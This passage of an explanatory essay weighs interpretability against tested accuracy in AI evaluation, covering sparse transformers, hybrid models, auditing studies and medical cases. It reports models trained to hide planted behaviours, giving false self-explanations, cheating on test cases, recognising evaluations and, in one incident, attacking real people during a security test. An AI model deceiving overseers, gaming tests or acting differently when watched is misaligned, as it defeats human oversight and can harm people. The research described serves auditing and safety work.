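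They assumed that schools could tutor only a quarter of the students and that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. So besides accuracy, they measured precision among the quarter of cases each model ranked highest, meaning the share of those cases that really were failing students or expensive houses.

| | Best opaque model | Best interpretable model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
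| Accuracy, students | 89% | 88% | 77% |
| Accuracy, houses | 89% | 88% | 75% |
| Precision in the top quarter, students | 77% | 77% | 20% |
| Precision in the top quarter, houses | 85% | 78% | 20% |

The interpretable models had 92% and 93% of the opaque models' predictive power, measured as improvement in accuracy over the baseline, much as Hand's result would suggest. But for every 1,000 houses they inspected, assessors would have found 850 expensive ones using the best opaque model and 780 using the best interpretable model. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of this difference.

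The researchers recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property to measure how well they understood the models. Each participant used one opaque and one interpretable model. They predicted the model's output for a particular student or house, and then named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

On average, Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between opaque and interpretable models on either task. Participants even rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the most important feature was the one at the top of the diagram, or one at the bottom, despite instructions to the contrary. Among people in education, those who used the opaque model with no explanation of individual outputs made the best predictions.

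This doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. With about 160 answers in each group, the study could have missed a difference of roughly ten percentage points by chance. All participants saw a list of how important each feature was overall, so even users of the opaque model had some explanation of it. Some participants misunderstood the second task and looked for the feature that mattered most in the individual case.

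Bell and colleagues suggest that opaque models may often be both the most accurate and the most explainable. However, the opaque model participants used was a random forest, while the best results in the table came from XGBoost. For houses, the random forest's precision was 78%, the same as the decision tree's. The participants' answers therefore don't show how well people would understand the most precise model.

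### Language models designed to be interpretable

Language models are a harder test, because no simple model performs nearly as well. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI to make a neural network easier to follow. In an ordinary "dense" network, almost all the weights are nonzero, and each neuron connects to many others. The researchers trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually raised the share of zeros until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

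They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The part that remained is called a circuit. On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code.

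The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

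Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, so a developer with a fixed budget has to accept a much weaker model. For models of the same total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

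Later work has interpreted more of what sparse models contain but has not removed this limit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could individually explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights, far more than in dense models. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes scaling as a challenge and the training as much more expensive than usual.

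This drawback comes from one technique, and a better one might reduce it. Gao and colleagues point to inefficiencies in their training method, though they also think that sparse networks face fundamental limits. They have begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with a "bridge" that translates between the two. A company could then keep using the dense model and study the sparse one. But the sparse model would be a kind of surrogate, so researchers would have to test whether it was faithful to the dense model.

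### Hybrid models and who gets a readable decision

Developers can also combine a simple model with an opaque one. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend:

- No prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.
- More than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: will reoffend.
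- One to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.
- Anyone else: a random forest decides.

A hybrid can avoid losing accuracy if its rules handle only easy cases. Suppose a random forest is 95% accurate on 600 easy cases and 70% accurate on 400 hard ones, which makes it 85% accurate overall. If simple rules do equally well on the easy cases and the forest handles the rest, the hybrid is also 85% accurate, and people can follow 600 of its decisions. If the rules also handled the hard cases and were 60% accurate on them, overall accuracy would fall to 81%.

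The hybrid may be interpretable for most people, but those with hard cases still get an opaque decision. In the example above, no rule applies to defendants under 24, so the random forest decides all their cases.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured this inequality by calculating the share of each group whose cases the rules decide, then subtracting the lowest share from the highest. If the rules decide 80% of cases for older people and 30% for younger ones, the gap is 50 percentage points. The researchers tested four ways of building hybrids on three datasets about reoffending, income and employment, and compared groups by age, gender and race. The gaps were substantial in nearly all settings and approached 100 points in several. They were usually largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three-quarters of all cases. With one method, African-American defendants generally received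 fewer rule-based decisions than other racial groups.

Chance also affects who gets a readable decision. The researchers retrained each hybrid 1,000 times on resampled data and kept the models with similar accuracy. They scored each person as follows:

> arbitrariness = 1 − 2 × |share of models in which a rule decides the person's case − ½|

A person has a score of 1 if a rule decides their case in half of the models, and 0.2 if a rule decides it in 90% of them. Scores were highest when the rules and the opaque model decided more equal shares of the cases. A person could therefore be denied a readable decision just because of which of several equally accurate models the developer happened to choose.

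Jabbar Zare and colleagues then changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a gap of more than five percentage points in the training data. This greatly reduced the gaps on new data as well, with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. It did not make individual assignments less arbitrary, which makes sense, because two groups can have equal shares of readable decisions no matter which individuals receive them.

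A readable decision isn't always better for the person concerned. When one of the rules above predicts that a defendant will reoffend, the random forest might have made a more lenient or more accurate prediction. But the defendant can at least see which facts the rule used and check whether they are correct.

### Why model type is a poor measure

An evaluator needs separate scores for accuracy and interpretability to find out whether there is a trade-off between them. Suppose one model is 88% accurate and people correctly predict 80% of its outputs, while a second is 90% accurate and people correctly predict 85% of its outputs. The second model is better on both measures, so choosing it involves no trade-off. If people could predict only 70% of the second model's outputs, the evaluator would have to decide whether two more points of accuracy were worth ten fewer points of predictability.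 An evaluator who only labelled the first model "interpretable" and the second "opaque" could not distinguish these cases.

Models of the same type can differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. A decision tree with up to 20 yes-or-no questions in a row can have more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to take in. Size also mattered in the apartment experiments, where people predicted the outputs of the two-feature formula better than those of the eight-feature one.

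Even a small model of a supposedly interpretable type can be misleading. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that equally accurate additive models can contradict one another about the patterns in the data. Models that used very few features could also miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes models that predict demand for shared bicycles about equally well but show users noticeably different curves. Oh and Jin's argument implies that a user could understand one of these models perfectly and still be wrong about what affects demand.

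Researchers often measure size instead, such as the number of branches in a tree or connections in a circuit. Size is more informative than the type of model, but Billa and colleagues warn that there is no consistent, objective way to compare interpretability across types. For example, it is hard to say how many branches of a tree are equivalent to one curve in an additive model. Gao and colleagues treat circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. To check that people could understand the circuits, they studied three by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's work.

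Asking people to predict a model's outputs, as Bell and colleagues did, produces a number that evaluators can compare across any types of model. That number also depends on who the people are and what they see. Participants who used a linear model saw its formula and had to calculate each student's or house's score themselves. They might have predicted the same model much better if the screen had shown the calculated scores.

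## What examining a model's internals adds to testing its behaviour

The OpenAI researchers predicted one of their sparse model's mistakes by studying the circuit that closes brackets, rather than by trying one input after another. Similar predictions about large models would give researchers information that accuracy and reliability scores don't provide.

A model's internals can contain information that its scores on behavioural tests do not. Sun and Toneva compared the internal activity of 600 networks hard-coded to sort or count, rating similarity from 0 to 1. Similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The comparison separated two groups that the behavioural scores could not, although it would not have shown which group was sorting.

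### Three uses in evaluation

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could become a form of evaluation in its own right. They propose using it to find the causes of known failures, detect faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and predict failures.

A concept bottleneck model estimates concepts chosen by experts before it gives an answer. A model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, for example, might first estimate how narrow the joint space is. If the grade is wrong, a doctor can look for the wrong estimate and correct it. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues reported in 2020 that such corrections considerably improved a model's results. But each correction fixes only one answer, an expert must make it, and the concepts do not transfer easily to other tasks.

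For the second use, Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine *El doctor*. The translation is valid, because Spanish requires a gender and the English sentence gives none. But the model may have chosen the masculine because it associates doctors with men. Suppose researchers find a neuron that leads the model to write *el*, and in their data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could be responding to the profession or to the gender. To find out which, they have to test it on sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs.

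If the neuron responds to doctors of any gender, researchers can use it to detect bias in a single translation. A behavioural test would reveal the bias only as a pattern across many translations. But it would be much easier to run, so evaluators have little reason to look for neurons if they already suspect gender bias and only want to know how common it is.

The third use matters more, because it could suggest conditions that nobody has thought to test. Even if nobody had thought of gender bias in translation, researchers might notice that a model's internal activity mixes up gender and profession, and write test sentences about people whose gender is not the one usually associated with their profession. This example is hypothetical too. The bracket circuit is real, but it comes from a small model that researchers trained specifically to be easy to follow.

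### Three conditions, and methods that fall short

Lee and colleagues set three conditions for treating a claim about a model's internals as evaluation. It must be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, which means that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and that the finding holds for new kinds of input. And it must be predictive, so that it specifies what the model will do in conditions nobody has tried. They then judge four common families of methods:

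| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders: a second network breaks the model's activity into many "features", few of them active at once | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention: a display of which words the model draws on | No | No | No |
| Probing: a simple classifier checks whether the model's activity contains a given piece of information | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

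No family meets all three conditions. The entries are the researchers' judgments rather than experimental results, but they cite specific failures. In one case, researchers used a sparse autoencoder on a model processing chat conversations and found a feature connected with refusing harmful requests. The feature failed to generalize when the same model processed ordinary web text.

Researchers often test a feature by steering, which means strengthening or weakening it inside the model and watching the output. Lee and colleagues describe three problems with steering. Changing one feature can affect several behaviours. The same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. And several features can influence the same behaviour, in which case researchers have no principled way to decide which is the cause. Researchers may therefore learn little from steering about what causes a behaviour.

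### Hunting for a planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how useful these methods are by planting a behaviour in a model and asking investigators to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

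1. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with fictional documents describing the behaviour.
2. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder and a stronger method. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of teaching and two kinds of secrecy training make 56 models.
3. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always hold an ordinary conversation with the model.
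4. The agent finished with ten guesses, and another language model decided whether any of them described the planted behaviour.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools required no access to the model's internals. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and each exploited a different weakness of chat models:

| Tool, with a helper model writing the prompts | Success rate |
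|---|---|
| The model continues a piece of plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| The agent writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |

Without the helper model, the same three tools did no better than conversation, partly because the agent used them poorly. The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

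Five other tools used the model's internals. Their average effect, compared with conversation alone, depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder secrecy training | Stronger secrecy training |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional documents | +6.7 percentage points | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | Less than 1 point either way | −3.8 |

One tool, "honesty steering", lowers these averages. It pushes the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honest answers. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued them, which lowered its overall success rate to 22.3%. On the models in the top left of the table, honesty steering did 11 points worse than conversation, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%, against 40% for conversation. That gain is useful but limited to the easiest group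 of models. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points.

In one case, access to internals made a large difference. Some models argued against regulating AI, but only when a user mentioned specific legislation. Using conversation alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs on the version with documents and milder secrecy training. With a sparse autoencoder, it found features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. With "activation oracles", language models that describe another model's internal activity in words, it succeeded in 14. But with two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15. The researchers had refined their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the result may overstate how well all the tools work.

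The agent found another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, without help from any internal tool. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who mentioned working there. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

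The agent did not always reach the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a better investigator might have got more from the same evidence, so the experiment measures each tool together with the agent using it.

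### When a model explains itself falsely

A model that describes its own behaviour truthfully leaves an internal tool with little to add. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, point out that many studies don't check for this, so a tool can get credit for something that a simple question would have revealed. They express the limit as a formula:

> gain in accuracy from the tool ≤ √(½ × I)

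I is the information the tool adds to what an auditor already knows about the model's decisions from examples and the model's own explanation. If the examples and explanation reveal the whole rule behind the decisions, I is zero and the tool cannot help. The formula assumes an ideal auditor, who would ignore useless information and so never do worse with a tool than without it. Real auditors can do worse, as the agent that believed the false confessions did.

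To control what a model reveals, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of those facts. For example, a model might break a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the copies learned to explain their true rule, and a third learned to give a false explanation that named entirely different facts. The rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

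An auditor, consisting of two language models, saw ten decisions and in most conditions one extra source of information. It then predicted the model's decisions on 90 new cases:

| Extra information | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (internal) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
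| Gradients (internal) | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder (internal) | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing (internal) | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true, but did slightly worse than having no extra information when they were false. Gradients measure how much the output would change if one part of the input changed very slightly, and relevance patching is a related method. Both helped whether or not the model's explanations were true. The other internal methods did not reliably help.

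To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues analysed 80 models that decided whether to buy a car, using the scores that each method gave to the five of the ten facts that had only two possible values. With relevance patching, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in scores. With the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words, it explained only 2%, while which fact was being scored explained 47%. So the logit lens scores mostly reflected what was in the input, while the relevance patching scores reflected how the model used it.

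Prediction accuracy understates how much the better methods revealed. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the auditor identified the facts in the rule, penalizing both omissions and wrong inclusions. Among the models without explanation training, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. For rules with four facts, the score rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. To predict the model's decisions, an auditor who knows that risk matters still has to work out whether the threshold is 50 or 70. Identifying the facts would matter more to someone checking whether a bank's model uses race.

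Internal access also helped more when the auditor had fewer examples. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten percentage points where explanations were absent or false. An auditor without access can partly compensate by knowing what kind of rule to look for. A program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples was 78.5% accurate on the models with false explanations, about the same as relevance patching. But its designers knew that the hidden rule was a decision tree, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about an ordinary language model.

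*Pando* may be unfair to sparse autoencoders. Its auditor already had a list of all ten facts and had to find the few that mattered. A sparse autoencoder's strength should be suggesting a topic that nobody had thought of, as one did for the model opposed to AI regulation. Zhong and colleagues defend their simple design by arguing that methods which fail there are unlikely to succeed on real models. That argument is stronger for methods meant to identify the causes of a decision, such as circuit tracing.

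### Models that recognize a test

Evaluators who rely on behavioural tests assume that a model will behave the same way in use as it does in the test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments, in which people may behave differently because they know someone is studying them. A model that recognizes a safety test might deliberately do badly on it or appear better behaved than it is, to get released or to avoid further training. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that such a model could seem harmless during evaluation and act differently afterwards.

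Passing a test can be weaker evidence of safety if unsafe models recognize the test. Suppose that one model in ten is unsafe, that a safe model passes 99% of the time, and that an unsafe model passes 40% of the time if it doesn't recognize the test and always passes if it does.

| | Unsafe models never recognize the test | Unsafe models recognize it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unsafe model passes | 40% | 94% |
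| Chance that a model is unsafe, given that it passed | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| Chance that a model is unsafe, given that it failed | 87% | 40% |

In the second column, a pass barely changes the original estimate of 10%, but a failure still quadruples it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Their advice follows an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during a UK government security test, attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

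AI models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that some models can now solve fairly hard problems without writing out their steps, so reading their reasoning reveals less.

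A model can consider the possibility of a test without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure whether awareness of a test affected behaviour by having an investigator examine the model's internal activity with interpretability tools and a judge score how far that awareness had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These scores could reveal awareness that a model never mentions, which behavioural tests would miss. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

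*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct, and substantially lowered it if the stated purpose was wrong. Safety tests can therefore make a model look worse than it is if the model misidentifies what they measure.

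A small experiment on another model seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one artificial task. The two results may also be compatible, because the added sentence mentioned behaviour, which was a strong hint about the test's purpose.

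Both experiments measured the effect of test awareness by changing a prompt and observing what the model did, without looking inside it. This works when the evaluator can add or remove the clue that reveals the test. Internal methods become more important when a model uses clues the evaluator hasn't noticed to infer that it is being tested.

### Whether the methods are reliable enough

Even if scores leave out important information, current methods of examining a model's internals may be unable to supply it. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal processes that produce a model's behaviour, and asks whether such understanding makes AI safer. It says it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly. It lists known problems, including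 features that change when researchers repeat the analysis with a different random seed, and the danger that partial understanding will create false confidence.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success, and Sun and Toneva note that the field has no precise definition of a valid interpretation. They cite work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues showing that several algorithms can fit the same circuit, and several circuits can fit the same algorithm. Two research teams could therefore give incompatible explanations of the same model that both pass the usual checks.

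These objections are strongest against using internal methods to declare a model safe. Failing to find a dangerous feature is weak evidence that none exists when the search often misses things. They have less force against using the methods to generate leads. The agent that found the opposition to AI regulation did not have to trust the sparse autoencoder, because it could ask the model about policy and see what it said. False leads still have a cost. In *AuditBench*, agents that read summaries from an automated testing tool asked the model only about a third as many questions of their own, and missed behaviours that they would otherwise have found. (That tool used no internal access, so the danger is not peculiar to interpretability.)

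Evaluators need to know how accurate and reliable an internal method is before relying on it, as with any other instrument. For instance, Anthropic's figure of 43% is hard to interpret without knowing how often its procedure falsely detects awareness or fails to detect it.

The formula for outcome consistency, introduced earlier for AI agents, also applies to audits. When the agent audited the model opposed to AI regulation using only conversation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. Its consistency was 0.77 because it nearly always failed. With the sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, so its consistency was zero. The audit with the autoencoder was far more useful despite being less consistent, but a company that ran it once would have had only a 50% chance of finding the behaviour. Four independent runs would have had about a 94% chance of finding it at least once, provided that someone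 could then pick out the correct guess.

A success rate on planted behaviours also measures only part of a method's accuracy. All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the success rate resembles the sensitivity of a medical test. To measure specificity, researchers would have to audit models with nothing planted and count how many are wrongly flagged. Suppose an audit detects 58% of hidden behaviours and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. If 20 models out of 1,000 have a hidden behaviour, the audit will correctly flag about 12 and wrongly flag 98, so only about one in nine flagged models will have a hidden behaviour.

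Even a complete set of scores would measure the method's performance only on planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training changes a small, fairly readable part of a model, which may make the planted behaviour easier to find. A tendency that develops gradually during ordinary training could be spread more widely through the network, so an audit that finds 58% of planted behaviours might find far fewer tendencies of this kind.

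## Whether proven reliability is enough without transparency

Methods for examining a model's internals still miss a great deal, so an evaluator might prefer to rely on thorough testing instead. Some philosophers defend this on principle. They argue that a doctor with good evidence that a system's outputs are usually correct has enough reason to believe them, even if nobody can explain how the system works.

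### London's argument from medicine

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, credits the philosopher Alex John London with first setting out this position for medical AI, in 2019. London starts by comparing medical AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients benefited because doctors had good evidence that the drugs helped.

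London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers know the forces on a bridge well enough to calculate whether it will stand, so their explanation of a design is good evidence that the design is sound. Medical theories are much less complete, and some plausible ones have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In a trial that gave large doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, more of them developed cancer and more died than in the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

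London concludes that where knowledge of causes is poor, tested accuracy should count for more than explanation. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is simpler will misdiagnose more patients, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say exactly what the adjustment is based on, and a model is easier to test on thousands of cases than a doctor is.

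London proposes far more testing than measuring accuracy. Regulators would approve a model only for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific illnesses. Developers would test it on several datasets to find where it performs poorly, compare it with existing care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep auditing it afterwards. Few products can meet this standard yet, as the earlier count of devices tested on patient outcomes showed.

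The comparison with drugs also depends on this kind of testing. Aspirin and lithium are successes, but London notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. Doctors can trust a drug without knowing how it works because trials have removed most of the ones that don't work. An opaque model that has passed only its developer's own test is more like a drug that has just entered development.

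### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view with a general theory called computational reliabilism. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Doctors are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable in the philosophers' sense, whether or not anyone can follow the calculation.

In a fuller version of the theory, Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. This refers to a tendency as well as a track record, so the algorithm must also be likely to get suitable new cases right. Nobody can observe a tendency directly, and people have to infer it from what Durán calls reliability indicators. He sorts these into three types and illustrates them with BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and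 suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19:

- **Technical performance** includes accuracy, error rates, validation against real data, and the past record of the methods used. BenevolentAI used a search method that had already worked well on similar problems.
- **Scientific practice** concerns whether the system builds in sound knowledge of its field and whether experts helped to develop it. BenevolentAI drew on accepted biology about how diseases, genes and drugs are related.
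- **Social assessment** is what happens when other people debate, test and try to replicate the outputs. Critics pointed out that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the debate clarified which patients the suggestion suited.

Durán holds that good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, and that adding scientific practice is still not enough.

The theory does not specify how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict, as Durán acknowledges, so two evaluators could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a system is reliable. Grote calls the 2021 version a promising research programme that is too vague to guide anyone. Under its formal definition, a reliable system is more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that happened to be right before. Grote objects that a model could meet this standard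 by being slightly better than a very poor predecessor. Durán's later phrase, "most of the time", sets only a low minimum. A system that calculated the right dose of chemotherapy for 51% of patients would satisfy it but be far too dangerous to use.

### The pneumonia model and patients with asthma

Both sides of this debate discuss a mid-1990s study that compared several kinds of model for predicting how dangerous a patient's pneumonia was. Doctors could send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients to hospital. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, recalls that neural networks were the most accurate, but the team judged them unsafe and used logistic regression instead.

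The warning came from a different model, which learned readable rules from data. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthmatic patients in the data had in fact died less often, because doctors considered them to be in great danger, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek treatment sooner.

Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, that 20% would die without it, and that 10% of other patients die. A model that gives asthmatic patients a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated for the hospital's past patients. But if the hospital sent 1,000 of them home because of this estimate, 200 would die instead of 50. Testing the model on more records from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, since the asthmatic patients in those records also received intensive care.

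Caruana sees the case as evidence that interpretability can expose a danger that accuracy hides. Caruana and others later built generalized additive models for the same problem, which revealed more such patterns. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, patients with chest pain or heart disease also appeared to be at lower risk. The neural network of the 1990s had probably learned this too, but nobody realized it because the rule-based system had no rules about those conditions. Correcting only the asthma problem would have left the other two in place.

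London draws a different lesson from the case that Caruana, Lou and colleagues described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The model correctly predicted who would die under standard care, which is useful for finding patients who need more care than they usually get. It had never been tested on predicting who would survive at home. On this view, using it for that purpose would have been the mistake, and each model should be restricted to the task it has been validated for. London adds that interpretability can even encourage the mistake, because people who see a plausible pattern may take it for a cause they can act on.

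London is right that the model's predictions were correct and that people could have found the problem without looking inside the model. Anyone who asked how the hospital had treated the patients in the data would have had reason to worry. But they would not have known from this which patients were in danger. The researchers already knew about the problem with asthma and still missed the similar problems with chest pain and heart disease for years.

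Reading the rule revealed the danger before anyone was harmed. London's preferred test, a trial that measures patients' health, would probably have revealed it too, but only if the model had influenced who went home. If doctors had ignored its advice during the trial, they would have kept giving asthmatic patients intensive care, and the prediction would still have looked correct.

Caruana's case is therefore good evidence that someone should examine an interpretable model trained on the same data before a hospital relies on an opaque one, but it doesn't show that the model in use must be interpretable. People can also find a bad pattern without knowing how to correct it. Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* says that such patterns are easy to remove from an additive model. But if developers removed the effect of asthma in the invented example, the model would treat asthmatic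 patients like everyone else and estimate their risk at about 10%, when their true risk if sent home is 20%. The developers would need other evidence to correct that estimate.

Durán reads the case in a third way. The model performed well technically, but physicians expected a risk score to assume the same level of care for every patient, and this one did not. He treats that mismatch as a failure of social assessment, so he also doesn't think the model's accuracy is enough to make it reliable.

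### Accurate face classification and unjustified beliefs

Durán makes the same point with a much less sympathetic example. In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) used 1,856 photographs of faces to train four kinds of classifier to distinguish convicted criminals from other people. They claimed the results established that criminality can be validly inferred from a face.

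Durán says that the best classifier, a neural network, was right about 95% of the time. That figure comes from an AUC of 0.954, which measures how often the network ranks a pair of photographs correctly. The network labelled 89.51% of photographs correctly, the figure quoted in *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020). It had clearly learned something, since calling everyone a non-criminal would have been about 60% accurate, with roughly 1,120 of the photographs showing people without convictions.

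Wu and Zhang checked whether their model had memorized the photographs by retraining it with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. This is evidence that the real labels matched some pattern in the images, but the pattern need not have been in the faces. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* attributes the high accuracies in such studies to poor experimental design, in which other differences between the two sets of images coincided with the labels. The X-ray models that recognized the source of an image instead of the disease had the same problem.

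Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network contains no knowledge of either. Wu and Zhang might be justified in saying that the network sorts their photographs correctly, but not in believing that a particular person is a criminal. In Durán's terms, the network has some indicators of technical performance but none of sound scientific practice. He compares the network with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move.

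This objection does not fit well with Durán's definition of reliability. A face classifier that was right about most new people would count as reliable, because its outputs would be true most of the time, even if it had little to do with criminology. The objection is stronger as a claim about evidence. Without a theory connecting faces to crime, there is little reason to expect a result from 1,856 photographs to hold for other people. The comparison with Ptolemy raises a separate issue, because an astronomer could reasonably believe Ptolemy's predictions and reject his mechanism, much as Oh and Jin recommend for opaque scientific models.

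The rarity of criminals is another reason not to call anyone a criminal based on the network's output. Even if the network really were 95% accurate for both criminals and non-criminals, only about 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals in a population where 1% are.

### Reliability in new conditions

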